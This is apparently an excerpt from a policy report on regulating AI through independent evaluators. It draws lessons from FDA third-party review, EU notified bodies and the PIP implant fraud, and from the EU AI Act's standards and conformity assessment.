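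Both new laws also contain provisions meant to limit duplication. California must, where practicable, accept audits and reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Illinois will let developers follow federal rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least equivalent, including on independent audits. Trump's voluntary review process for frontier models would not qualify, because it doesn't require independent audits.

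State rules for approving evaluators could fragment more than state rules for developers. If Virginia and other states each wrote their own criteria for IVOs, a small testing firm might need several designations to do the same work, while a large accounting firm could afford them all. States could avoid much of this by accepting one another's designations, but they would have to trust evaluators approved by the state with the lowest requirements.

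## Medical devices in the United States: the regulator reviews most devices itself

In 1997 Congress let private firms review medical devices on behalf of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Nearly 30 years later, they handle fewer than 2% of the most common type of application, and the FDA reviews the rest itself.

Medical devices are a useful precedent for AI because they range from bandages to pacemakers and keep changing after they go on sale. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the FDA counted 77 applications for new high-risk devices or for changes that needed substantial clinical data, and 486 other requests to change approved high-risk devices, according to its *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments*. Many devices contain AI, and in a draft plan for 2028 to 2032, the FDA lists generative and agentic AI among the technologies for which it needs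 more expertise.

### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, class II covers moderate-risk devices, and class III covers devices such as pacemakers, whose failure could kill. Many class I devices need no review before sale. Most class II devices need a 510(k) submission, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. A class III device usually needs premarket approval (PMA), for which the company must provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The De Novo route is for new types of device that have no predicate but don't carry enough risk to need a PMA.

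The FDA would review the hospital assistant only if it counted as a medical device, which depends largely on what the vendor says it is for. The first such assistant would probably take the De Novo route. Competing vendors could then file 510(k)s comparing their assistants with it, which would be quicker but would show only that each new assistant was about as good as an older one. If the first assistant got one dose in a hundred dangerously wrong, later ones could be cleared with the same error rate.

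### Who pays for the reviews

The FDA spent $682.6 million on device reviews in fiscal 2025, nearly 70 times the annual funding of NIST's AI testing centre. The money supported the equivalent of 2,048 full-time staff. Companies' fees covered 60% of the cost, up from 48% in 2021, and taxpayers covered the rest, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments of 2022*. The current fees come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*:

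| Route | Fee from October 2026 | FDA's target for fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | Decide 95% within 90 days |
| De Novo | $191,020 | Decide 70% within 150 days |
| PMA | $636,732 | Decide 90% within 180 days, or 320 if outside advisers take part |

Small businesses pay a quarter of these amounts. Most manufacturing sites also pay $13,785 a year to register, and registration brings in about two-thirds of the fee income. All the fees go into a common pool. A company pays when it applies, whatever the result, and can't take its application to a rival regulator. The FDA therefore has less reason to please any one company than a private evaluator with a few large clients would.

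The industry as a whole has more influence. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates the terms with device companies. For the 2028–2032 agreement, the FDA negotiated with two trade associations for six months and held separate monthly consultations with patient groups, health professionals and researchers, according to the Federal Register (2026). In return for the fees, the FDA promises to meet certain goals. All 25 review goals in the current agreement concern speed, and none measures whether cleared devices turned out to be safe. In 2025 the FDA could raise an extra $17.3 million because it had met a goal for giving companies prompt feedback before they applied.

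The FDA can spend the fees only on reviewing applications, which may help explain why it is short of staff for work after the review. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that a lack of staff limited the FDA's oversight of recalls, of which there were 3,934 in five years. An AI regulator with the same fee rules could have enough staff for tests before release but too few to deal with faults that users discover afterwards.

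Fees don't protect the FDA from politics either. *Device firms back latest MDUFA deal, while patients want more postmarket safety*, an article reposted by the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund, reports that the Trump administration cut thousands of the agency's workers and that the head of one of the two trade associations said he had hoped for more device reviewers by now.

Congress has set some limits to stop private money and inspectors from replacing public ones. The FDA can collect and spend the fees only if taxpayer funding stays above a minimum. If the FDA's own spending on factory inspections falls below a rising minimum for two years in a row, it can no longer let accredited private firms carry out certain inspections. A government that approves private AI evaluators could copy this second rule, which would discourage it from cutting its own laboratory's budget and relying on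 private laboratories.

### How long a review takes

The FDA's targets count only the days when it is working on an application. For 510(k)s from fiscal 2025, it took 76 days on average, and companies took another 66 days to answer its questions. According to FDA data to June 2026, it decided 98% of these applications within its 90-day target. But the FDA and the industry also share a goal for total time, and they missed it for 510(k)s from fiscal 2024, which took an average of 144 days against a goal of 124.

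The gap is larger for PMAs. The FDA itself spent about 170 days on each review on average, according to its *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2025). MedTech Dive (2026) reports that devices approved in the first half of 2026 took an average of 599 days in total, though a few very slow cases raised the figure. An AI developer planning a release would care about the total, because it can't sell the product while answering the regulator's questions.

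### Private reviewers without the final say

The 510(k) Third Party Review Program lets a company send its application to a private reviewer first. Only class I and II devices can qualify. The FDA decides which types are eligible based on their risk, whether they are permanent implants and whether they sustain or support life, according to the law firm C&M Health Law. The FDA also approves the reviewers, trains them, audits their work and decides whether to renew their approval. It calls this accreditation, but the process is closer to designation because a government agency authorises the reviewers directly.

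The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* divides the process into up to four stages:

1. The private reviewer examines the application, gets the company to fix any problems and sends the FDA a recommendation.
2. The FDA checks whether it has everything it needs for a decision. If not, it asks for more information and puts the application on hold.
3. The private reviewer gets the answers from the company and updates its report.
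4. The FDA makes the final decision, which in Europe would belong to a private certifier.

By law, the FDA has 30 days to decide, not counting time on hold. It met this deadline for 71% of its decisions on applications from fiscal 2025.

Few companies use the programme. In fiscal 2025 the FDA accepted 67 applications from private reviewers and received 3,966 directly, so the private share was about 1.7%. The FDA's report lists nine organisations, but two of them handled 65 of the 67 applications. An FDA performance report from January 2018 listed only one organisation with at least five completed reviews, according to FDAnews' *FDA Reports Underused Third Party Review Program for 510(k)s* (2018). BioWorld's *Third-party reviews of 510(k) applications trending nearly flat since 2018* describes only modest growth in the number of applications over the next few years.

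### Why companies stay away

A company that chooses a private reviewer avoids the FDA's fee but has to pay the reviewer. On average, it doesn't save any time:

| 510(k)s from fiscal 2025 | Sent directly to the FDA | Sent to a private reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average time with the FDA | 76 days | 41 days |
| Average time with the company or private reviewer | 66 days | 101 days |
| Average total, before rounding | 141 days | 141 days |

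The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contain different devices. But the riskiest types don't qualify for private review, so one would expect private review to be faster.

FDA staff often repeat the private reviewer's work, which is one reason private review isn't faster. In 2018 the FDA planned to end substantial re-review of almost all these applications within three years, according to Citeline's *Third-Party Review*. The FDA's draft plan for 2028 to 2032 still lists "eliminating routine re-review" as an objective. One encouraging sign is that in the first half of fiscal 2026, the FDA made at least half of its decisions on applications from Third Party Review Group, one of the two busy firms, in just one day. But that covers only ten decisions, and slower cases were still pending.

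The FDA has some reason to recheck private reviewers' work. They recommended clearance for all 233 applications that entered the programme from October 2022 and had a final outcome by March 2026. Companies can fix or withdraw weak applications before the reviewer sends them on, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers are lenient. But it should leave the FDA with better applications than usual. For fiscal 2023 to 2025, the FDA found that 9 of the 184 privately reviewed devices it ruled on were not equivalent to their predicates, or about 5%, compared with 4.5% for direct applications. Nine cases are too few to rank the two groups, but they give the FDA little evidence that it could safely stop checking.

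Enzyme, a consultancy, points out that private reviewers also can't see confidential data about the predicate device. They can consult FDA staff during the review, but this uses some of the staff time that the programme was supposed to save. A private AI evaluator could have the same problem if it had to compare a new model with a competitor's.

The FDA spent $1.6 million of its fee income on the programme in fiscal 2025, or about $24,000 for each application it accepted. That is close to the fee it charged that year for a 510(k) submitted directly to the agency, and it received no fee for those reviewed privately.

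The FDA could fully re-review a random sample of cases and accept the other recommendations unless something looked wrong. This would work better in a larger programme. If a private reviewer made a serious mistake in 5% of its cases, a sample of seven, about a tenth of the yearly total, would have only a 30% chance of including such a mistake. The FDA needs more cases to learn which private reviewers it can trust, but companies have little reason to submit devices through the programme while the FDA repeats the reviewers' work.

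Some critics do not want to give private reviewers more responsibility. *FDA Addresses Questions on 510(k) Third-Party Review Program* (Brennan, 2019) reports that commenters on the FDA's 2018 draft guidance claimed the programme makes it harder for patients and doctors to work out which devices are safe. This concern is weaker because the FDA still makes the final decision.

Judging by the FDA's programme, the gradual handover to private firms that Stein and colleagues describe may take decades. California could face a similar problem if its agencies came to rely on IVO reports but had their own staff redo the tests.

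### Accepting a laboratory's results

Under the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA), private laboratories run specific tests, such as checking whether a device's materials harm living tissue, whereas third-party reviewers assess whole applications. Accreditation bodies recognised by the FDA check each laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, and against the FDA's requirements for the test it runs. The manufacturer includes a summary of the test results in its application.

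The scheme is voluntary and is meant to give the FDA enough confidence in the laboratory that the agency asks fewer questions about how the test was done. The FDA still decides whether the results, together with the other evidence, are good enough for the device to go on sale.

This is easier to trust than a private review of the whole application because the laboratory follows an agreed method and makes fewer judgements. But the FDA plans more training to keep its staff's questions relevant to what the summary must contain, which suggests some staff still ask for too much. It also wants to make some chemical tests more repeatable, so even established laboratory methods can give inconsistent results.

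The hospital assistant's dosing test could work the same way. An accredited laboratory would run the questions and report the errors, and the FDA would decide how many were acceptable. But there is no agreed test method, and settling on one will be even harder for frontier models.

### Approving updates in advance

An accredited laboratory's report covers only the version it tested, but a company may retrain its AI model a few months later. If every significant update needed a new 510(k), the company could spend much of the year waiting. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids this by letting the FDA approve certain future changes when it first reviews the device.

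Suppose a company makes software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, so that radiologists can read the urgent ones first. It finds 92% of the collapsed lungs in a test set of 500 cases. The company expects to retrain it for two more brands of X-ray machine, so it includes a PCCP in its application. The plan has three parts:

- **The changes.** The company may retrain the model on images from the two new brands. It may not add other diseases or start using the software on children.
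- **The method.** The company explains where the new images will come from and how it will keep test images out of the training data. The new version must find at least 92% of collapsed lungs for every brand, without raising more false alarms than before.
- **The effects.** The company describes the benefits and risks of the changes, such as better results on one brand at the expense of another, and how the tests would reveal a problem.

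The FDA reviews the plan along with the software. Six months later the company retrains the model and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application; otherwise it has to keep the old version. Adding pneumonia would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

Because the company runs these tests itself, the plan should limit the number of attempts or require a final test on images the company has never used. A version that really finds only 91% of collapsed lungs would still score 92% or more on about a quarter of 500-case tests. If the company made five such versions and tested each on fresh cases, it would have about a three-in-four chance of at least one pass. The plan should also require the company to compare each update with the version the FDA reviewed. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the last,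 five updates could reduce the detection rate from 92% to 87%. An accredited laboratory could hold the final test images, which would give the FDA an independent check without another full review.

PCCPs suit AI systems with a narrow purpose, predictable changes and a test that would catch a harmful update. The hospital assistant's vendor could use one to add new dosing guidelines if the assistant then had to pass a fixed set of questions on both old and new drugs. Replacing the underlying language model would be much harder to approve in advance, because the new model could fail in ways that the old questions don't cover. The vendor would also need a contract that stops its supplier from changing the model without notice.

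A new frontier model would not fit such a plan. Its developer can't list everything the model will be able to do, and a test written for the previous model could miss a new dangerous ability. A PCCP could still cover a small change to an existing model, such as an update to the filter that blocks questions about weapons, if the developer repeated the relevant safety tests. Systems that learn continuously from their users would qualify only if the company tested each change before it reached patients. The FDA has not settled all of these questions. In its draft plan, it promises to discuss PCCPs, generative AI, adaptive algorithms and AI agents with the industry at least once a year.

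## Medical devices in Europe: private bodies certify

Before selling a pacemaker or a breast implant in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body rather than approval from a government agency. The manufacturer hires the notified body, which is usually a private company. In 2010 French inspectors found that one manufacturer had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while its notified body kept renewing its certificates. The EU responded with stricter rules, which led to a shortage of certifiers.

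### How a device gets its CE mark

A manufacturer uses the CE mark to declare that its product meets EU law, and can then sell the product in every member state. The law sets broad safety requirements, and European standards bodies write the technical details, as Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. If a product follows a standard that the European Commission has officially listed, the law presumes that it meets the requirements. Manufacturers of low-risk products can add the mark without outside checks.

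For a higher-risk device such as a breast implant, the process has five steps:

1. A national authority designates certifiers that it considers competent and independent, and notifies the Commission of its choice (hence "notified body").
2. The manufacturer chooses one of these bodies, signs a contract with it and pays its fees.
3. The notified body audits the manufacturer's procedures for designing, making and checking the device, and inspects the factory. For the riskiest devices, it also examines a dossier on the design.
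4. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer adds the CE mark.
5. The notified body returns periodically to check that the manufacturer still follows its procedures. If the device no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the manufacturer fixes the problem.

If the vendor sold the hospital assistant as a guide to treatment, it would normally need a certificate from a notified body, which would cover hospitals in all 27 member states. But the notified body would be working for the vendor whose product it was judging.

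### The PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French implant maker, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. PIP stated in its paperwork that it filled its implants with medical silicone gel from NuSil, an American supplier. A criminal investigation later established that PIP began using a much cheaper, unauthorised gel in October 2002.

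In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, so PIP had to submit its implant design for approval. TÜV approved it in March 2004. That year PIP made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined, and bought no NuSil gel.

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. PIP's employees hid the unauthorised gel when they heard that an audit was coming.

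In 2009 the French regulator was told of possible problems with the implants. Its inspectors went to the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the wrong gel. TÜV suspended PIP's certificates, PIP went into liquidation, and courts later convicted its managers of fraud. Because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution.

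Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A lawyer for a victims' association put the number at 400,000, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. PIP had used the two gels at random, so a woman could not find out which one she had without surgery.

### What TÜV missed and what the rules left out

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. A German court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the rules required of a notified body. It answered in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017).

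The court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They did have a duty to be alert. If evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, they had to take all necessary steps to find out. Together with the later French judgments, this makes it possible to compare TÜV's work with its obligations:

| Check | Did the rules require it? | What TÜV did |
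|---|---|---|
| Audit PIP's procedures and inspect its factory | Yes | Made eight visits, all announced |
| Examine the design dossier | Yes, after implants moved to the highest risk class | Approved a design that named the permitted gel |
| Visit without warning | Only if evidence suggested a problem | Made no such visit from 1998 to 2008 |
| Examine finished implants | Only if evidence suggested a problem | Never ordered this from 1998 to 2008 |
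| Compare gel purchases with production | Only if evidence suggested a problem | Checked the purchasing department from 2004 but missed the discrepancy |

The Court of Justice also ruled that the purpose of notified bodies' role in certification is to protect patients, even though manufacturers hire them. But it left the conditions for compensating patients to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

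French courts took longer to reach a consistent answer. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021, ruling on a different group of claims, the Aix court held TÜV liable. It admitted claims from 13,456 women and upheld a provisional payment of €3,000 each for anxiety, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected claims from another 6,205 women who had not shown that they received the model that TÜV had certified.

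In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had been at fault. The main evidence was in PIP's purchasing records. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from its database but had not altered the figures for NuSil gel. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, so they could have noticed that PIP was making thousands of implants without buying the gel to fill them. The court considered this an obvious anomaly that called for a surprise visit.

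Other accounts of the records differ. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal, and the Court of Justice, relying on the German case, said that TÜV never inspected business records. The French account is probably more reliable on both points because it draws on the criminal investigation, in which the auditors described how they checked supplies.

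TÜV argued that comparing purchases with production was complicated because PIP bought many materials, made several products and kept stocks. That would be a good defence for missing a small shortfall in gel purchases, but it is much weaker for a year in which PIP bought no gel.

A second judgment from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), describes signs of capture. Auditors from TÜV's French sister company had found serious, recurring problems with PIP's sterilisation and complaint handling, but they played these down, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew closer to the company over time. The court also allowed claims from people outside the EU, because the CE mark had given them confidence in the implants too.

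TÜV maintains that PIP deceived it along with everyone else, and that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products (TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023)). The criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud, but a certifier that is deceived can still be negligent in failing to notice the deception.

The Cour de cassation sent part of the case to an appeal court in Lyon, because the Aix court had blamed TÜV for certified implants from as early as April 2001, before the fraud began. It reached similar conclusions about the certifier's liability in January and June 2024, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

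According to the French courts, TÜV should have noticed the missing purchases at its audit in November 2004. A certifier that did only what the rules routinely required might therefore have missed the first two years of the fraud, but TÜV was largely at fault for missing the other five or so.

The vendor of the hospital assistant could commit a similar fraud by submitting one model for testing and supplying hospitals with a cheaper one. This would be easier to catch than PIP's fraud, because an evaluator could open an ordinary customer account and send the assistant some of the test questions every month without telling the vendor.

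### Shopping for a certifier

Manufacturers can choose between notified bodies, so a body known for strictness may lose business. In 2012 the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph investigated this by inventing a hip implant. Undercover reporters modelled it on a real metal hip that had been recalled worldwide, and presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The EU had 78 such bodies at the time.

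Medindia, a health news site, reported that the fake hip passed as acceptable even though its dossier showed that it released potentially toxic levels of metal into the body.

*Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes how reporters posing as manufacturers visited an office in Seoul in search of a certifier. A South Korean firm there introduced itself as the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. It had more than 1,000 clients and offered a "competitive" fee. One employee told the reporters, "We only focus on how to help our clients".

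The investigation showed that some certifiers and their partners were eager for business and that an obviously dangerous design could get through at least part of the process. It could not show how often this happened with real devices. The reporters approached fewer than a fifth of the notified bodies, and a certifier that offers an attractive quote may still examine the device properly.

However, a manufacturer needs only one lenient certifier, so the quality of the worst certifiers matters more than the average. Suppose each notified body independently had a 5% chance of being willing to pass a dangerous hip implant. A manufacturer that approached 14 of them would have about a 51% chance of finding a willing one, and one that approached all 78 would have a 98% chance.

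### Safety records on both sides of the Atlantic

The best-known comparison of the two systems is a cohort study in the BMJ by Hwang and colleagues (2016). They identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, then searched public and commercial databases up to January 2016 for safety alerts and recalls.

| | Approved first in the EU, or only there | Approved first in the United States |
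|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| Devices with a safety alert or recall | 62 (27%) | 11 (14%) |

After adjusting for differences between the devices, Hwang and colleagues found that those approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

The comparison also favours the American system because the two groups differ. Every device in the study had a CE mark, so the 77 approved first in the United States had passed both systems, while 103 of the other 232 never received American approval during the study. Some of the gap could therefore come from companies taking their riskier or less proven devices only to Europe. This would partly support the American system, since the FDA's stricter demands may have kept those devices away, but it would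 not show that the FDA is better at finding faults in the same device.

Alerts and recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A device can be recalled over a faulty label, and a dangerous one can stay on sale because nobody reports the problem. Still, the result comes closest to measuring how the two systems perform.

Lower requirements brought devices to European patients sooner. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined ten heart and blood vessel treatments that used 27 CE-marked devices. Only seven of the devices also had FDA approval, which came three to seven years after the CE mark. A patient with no other treatment might reasonably want earlier access, but would have less evidence that the device worked.

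Wild and colleagues could not see the clinical evidence that notified bodies had used, so they relied on Austrian assessments from around the same time. Other researchers had similar trouble. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of studies from both systems, reports that researchers sought details from 192 manufacturers whose devices had been the subject of British safety alerts, and only four supplied them. In an email quoted in *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, one notified body refused to share clinical data because it was "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer". The manufacturer is actually the client, but the reply makes clear that the notified body was considering the manufacturer's interests.

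### Stricter rules and fewer certifiers

The EU began to change the system before the courts had finished with PIP. In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers, or their most important suppliers, without notice, according to the text published by Lexaris. The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017, turned this into an obligation and changed several other rules:

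- **Surprise visits.** A notified body must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and test samples of the devices or check that they match the approved design. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so it would have faced at least one such visit.
- **Joint assessments.** Experts from the Commission and other member states help the national authority assess each body that applies for designation. This makes it harder for one country to approve a weak certifier whose certificates every other country must then accept.
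- **Stricter designation.** Existing notified bodies had to apply again and meet more detailed requirements for clinical expertise, independence and permanent staff.
- **Less shopping around.** A manufacturer must tell a notified body if another one has refused the device or if it withdrew an earlier application.

Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. The EU relied on closer supervision to control this conflict of interest, which took time. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had been designated under it, compared with 78 under the old rules in 2012. Brexit contributed to the drop by removing the British bodies. The number had risen to about 50 by 2025.

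These bodies had to assess new devices and reassess thousands of old ones. By October 2022 they had received about 8,100 applications and issued fewer than 2,000 certificates, according to figures the Commission published when it proposed extending the deadline. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Without an extension, hospitals could have lost access to devices that nobody had found to be unsafe.

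The EU has extended the deadlines several times because notified bodies lacked capacity, as A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* explains. In 2023 it moved the main deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if manufacturers applied for new certificates in time. Some devices can therefore stay on sale under the old rules for more than ten years after the EU decided those rules were too weak.

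A review in 2024 and 2025 found that the stricter new rules had improved safety but imposed high and often disproportionate costs on manufacturers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Small and medium-sized businesses make up about 90% of Europe's 38,000 medical technology companies, and a small company may struggle to pay for a long assessment while it has nothing to sell.

A government that wants private firms to test AI could run into the same problem. If it made testing compulsory before it had enough approved evaluators, it would have to delay safe products, extend its deadlines or approve weaker evaluators. It could avoid some of this by starting with the riskiest products and setting later deadlines for the rest, once it knew how many assessments the evaluators could complete in a year.

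### The December 2025 reform proposal

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a simpler version of the rules. According to Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would relax the risk classes of some devices, make notified bodies' timelines more predictable and end the requirement to recertify devices every five years. It would also change how the EU AI Act applies to medical devices. Four days earlier, the Commission had published separate draft rules on how notified bodies conduct assessments.

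In March 2026 the law firm Simmons & Simmons expected the proposed overhaul of EU medical device rules to be adopted by the summer (*EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*, 2026). But in July the European Parliament's health committee was still working from a draft report, which the industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed (*Medizinprodukte-Verordnung*, 2026). On 21 September Trevino described the proposal as still under debate.

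The certifiers object to parts of the reform. TÜV-Verband, the association that represents Germany's TÜV companies, warns in its statement *Medizinprodukte* that the reform would largely abolish unannounced audits and endanger patients. Certifiers earn money from audits, so they have an interest in keeping them. One of the association's members, TÜV Rheinland, made no unannounced visits to PIP in ten years.

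On this point, though, the PIP case supports the association. TÜV renewed its approval of PIP's quality system in 2004 and 2007, and issued a new certificate for the implants in 2009, while the fraud was under way. Scheduled renewals gave PIP time to prepare, whereas inspectors on a surprise visit would probably have found the gel. If the EU needs to reduce the workload of its notified bodies, cutting routine recertification would be safer than cutting unannounced visits.

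## The EU AI Act: standards, notified bodies and a testing office

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lets most companies check their own high-risk products, sends some to certifiers called notified bodies, and lets a public office test the most capable models. Only the office's testing powers had taken effect by late 2026. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk products until December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the standards and the notified bodies were not ready.

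### Three products

The Act sets similar requirements for all high-risk systems. The vendor must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records, allow human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. Who checks this before the product goes on sale varies by system.

Under the amended Act, set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own procedures and documents against the requirements. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. No outsider has to run the tool before employers use it, though national authorities can inspect it later and fine the vendor. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format may be exempt from the high-risk rules. The vendor also decides whether the exemption applies,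 but must document that decision.

The second product identifies people in a crowd by their faces. Its vendor may do its own assessment if it has followed harmonised standards, the European standards that the Commission has officially listed, for all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, it must hire a notified body. But if a system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body, so one part of the state would check what another part wants to use.

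The third is the hospital assistant, which is a medical device because it is sold as a guide to treatment. The notified body that certifies it as a device also checks it against the AI Act in the same assessment. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the vendor's tests, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. It could therefore put its own dosing questions to the assistant and learn more than it would from the vendor's paperwork.

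| Product | Who assesses it before sale | Date the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool | The vendor | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric system | A notified body, or the vendor if it follows harmonised standards; a public authority may replace the notified body for police and immigration systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Hospital assistant | The notified body that certifies it as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

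Under the biometric rule, every vendor of such a system needs an outside assessment while standards are missing, but can avoid it once they are complete. Completing the standards could therefore mean fewer independent checks of a technology that can track people without their knowledge.

### How a standard gains legal force

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, write the standards through a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. A document passes through five steps before it has legal force:

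1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular requirements. It made its first request for the AI Act in 2023.
2. JTC 21 writes a draft, and national standards bodies and other interested parties comment on it during an "enquiry".
3. The national bodies normally hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
4. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, as it explains in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
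5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

From then on, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, as a medical device would, but only for the requirements the standard covers, according to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies. A vendor can choose another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

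The first standard to complete all five steps was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard covers how a company manages its work, not how well its products perform, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". The standard also does not let the biometric vendor assess itself, because that option depends on standards for the system's own accuracy, security and oversight.

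Those standards were still drafts in 2026. The risk management standard went out for enquiry in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The cybersecurity standard reached the same stage that month and was forecast for publication in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* forecasts that the first part of a trustworthiness standard, covering record-keeping, will be published on 30 May 2027. JTC 21 had published 18 documents in all and was developing 35 more, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

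EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, the trustworthiness standard would take effect around the start of September 2027, leaving vendors of recruitment and biometric systems three months to apply it.

### The case for standards bodies

A public laboratory testing every high-risk product would need experts on toys, lifts, pressure equipment and many other products. The Act connects to 11 such product laws, and the standards bodies already have committees of engineers who work on these products. Companies that must apply a standard can also point out in advance which requirements no one could meet or measure. A ministry writing a test alone might miss such problems until vendors tried to use it.

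One standard can also serve several laws. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026. It lets makers of AI-controlled machinery rely on AI Act standards until machinery has its own standards. It also directs the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together.

A common standard could also make trade easier. If each of the 27 member states wrote its own test for bias in hiring, a vendor might have to pass all of them. Small companies would suffer most, since they would spread the cost over fewer sales. CEN's members outside the EU, including Britain's national standards body, also adopt European standards, so a vendor may be able to use the same method in those countries.

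### Slow work and missing votes

The Digital Omnibus cites the late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. iTeh Standards lists a due date of February 2025 for sending the trustworthiness standard to enquiry, but it was sent more than 15 months later. The cybersecurity standard reached that stage about eight months late.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. They can skip the formal vote on a draft if the enquiry goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. The standards bodies call this exceptional and temporary, and everyone who could take part in the enquiry before still can. But the change weakens the argument from consensus, because a hospital or trade union could point out a real fault in a draft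 and the standard could still gain legal force with that fault in it.

If the standards bodies miss their deadline or produce something inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. But the Omnibus lists common specifications among the things that were late, so this option has not yet solved the problem. A government that takes over drafting from a slow committee still has to find people who can write the document faster.

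### Who sits on the committee

Companies can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, but a patients' group or a small union often can't. A complainant to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave, had asked the Commission about the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21. The worry is reasonable because a company that helps write the requirements could favour those its product already meets.

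The usual reply is that companies know how their products fail, and that the Commission checks the finished standard. The Act also requires participants in standardisation to ensure a balanced representation of interests. These are real safeguards, but at that late stage the Commission can tell whether a standard contradicts the law more easily than whether the committee rejected a feasible stricter test. Paying independent experts to attend and publishing the reasons for major choices would make it easier to notice what the committee left out.

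Another objection is that some of the questions are not technical. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for engineering jobs, and 400 of the men and 200 of the women have the required degree. A tool that shortlists exactly those applicants makes no errors, but picks men twice as often as women. To shortlist both groups at the same rate, it would have to reject qualified men or accept women without the degree. Engineers can measure both kinds of inequality, but they have no special authority to say which one the law should forbid or how large a gap is tolerable.

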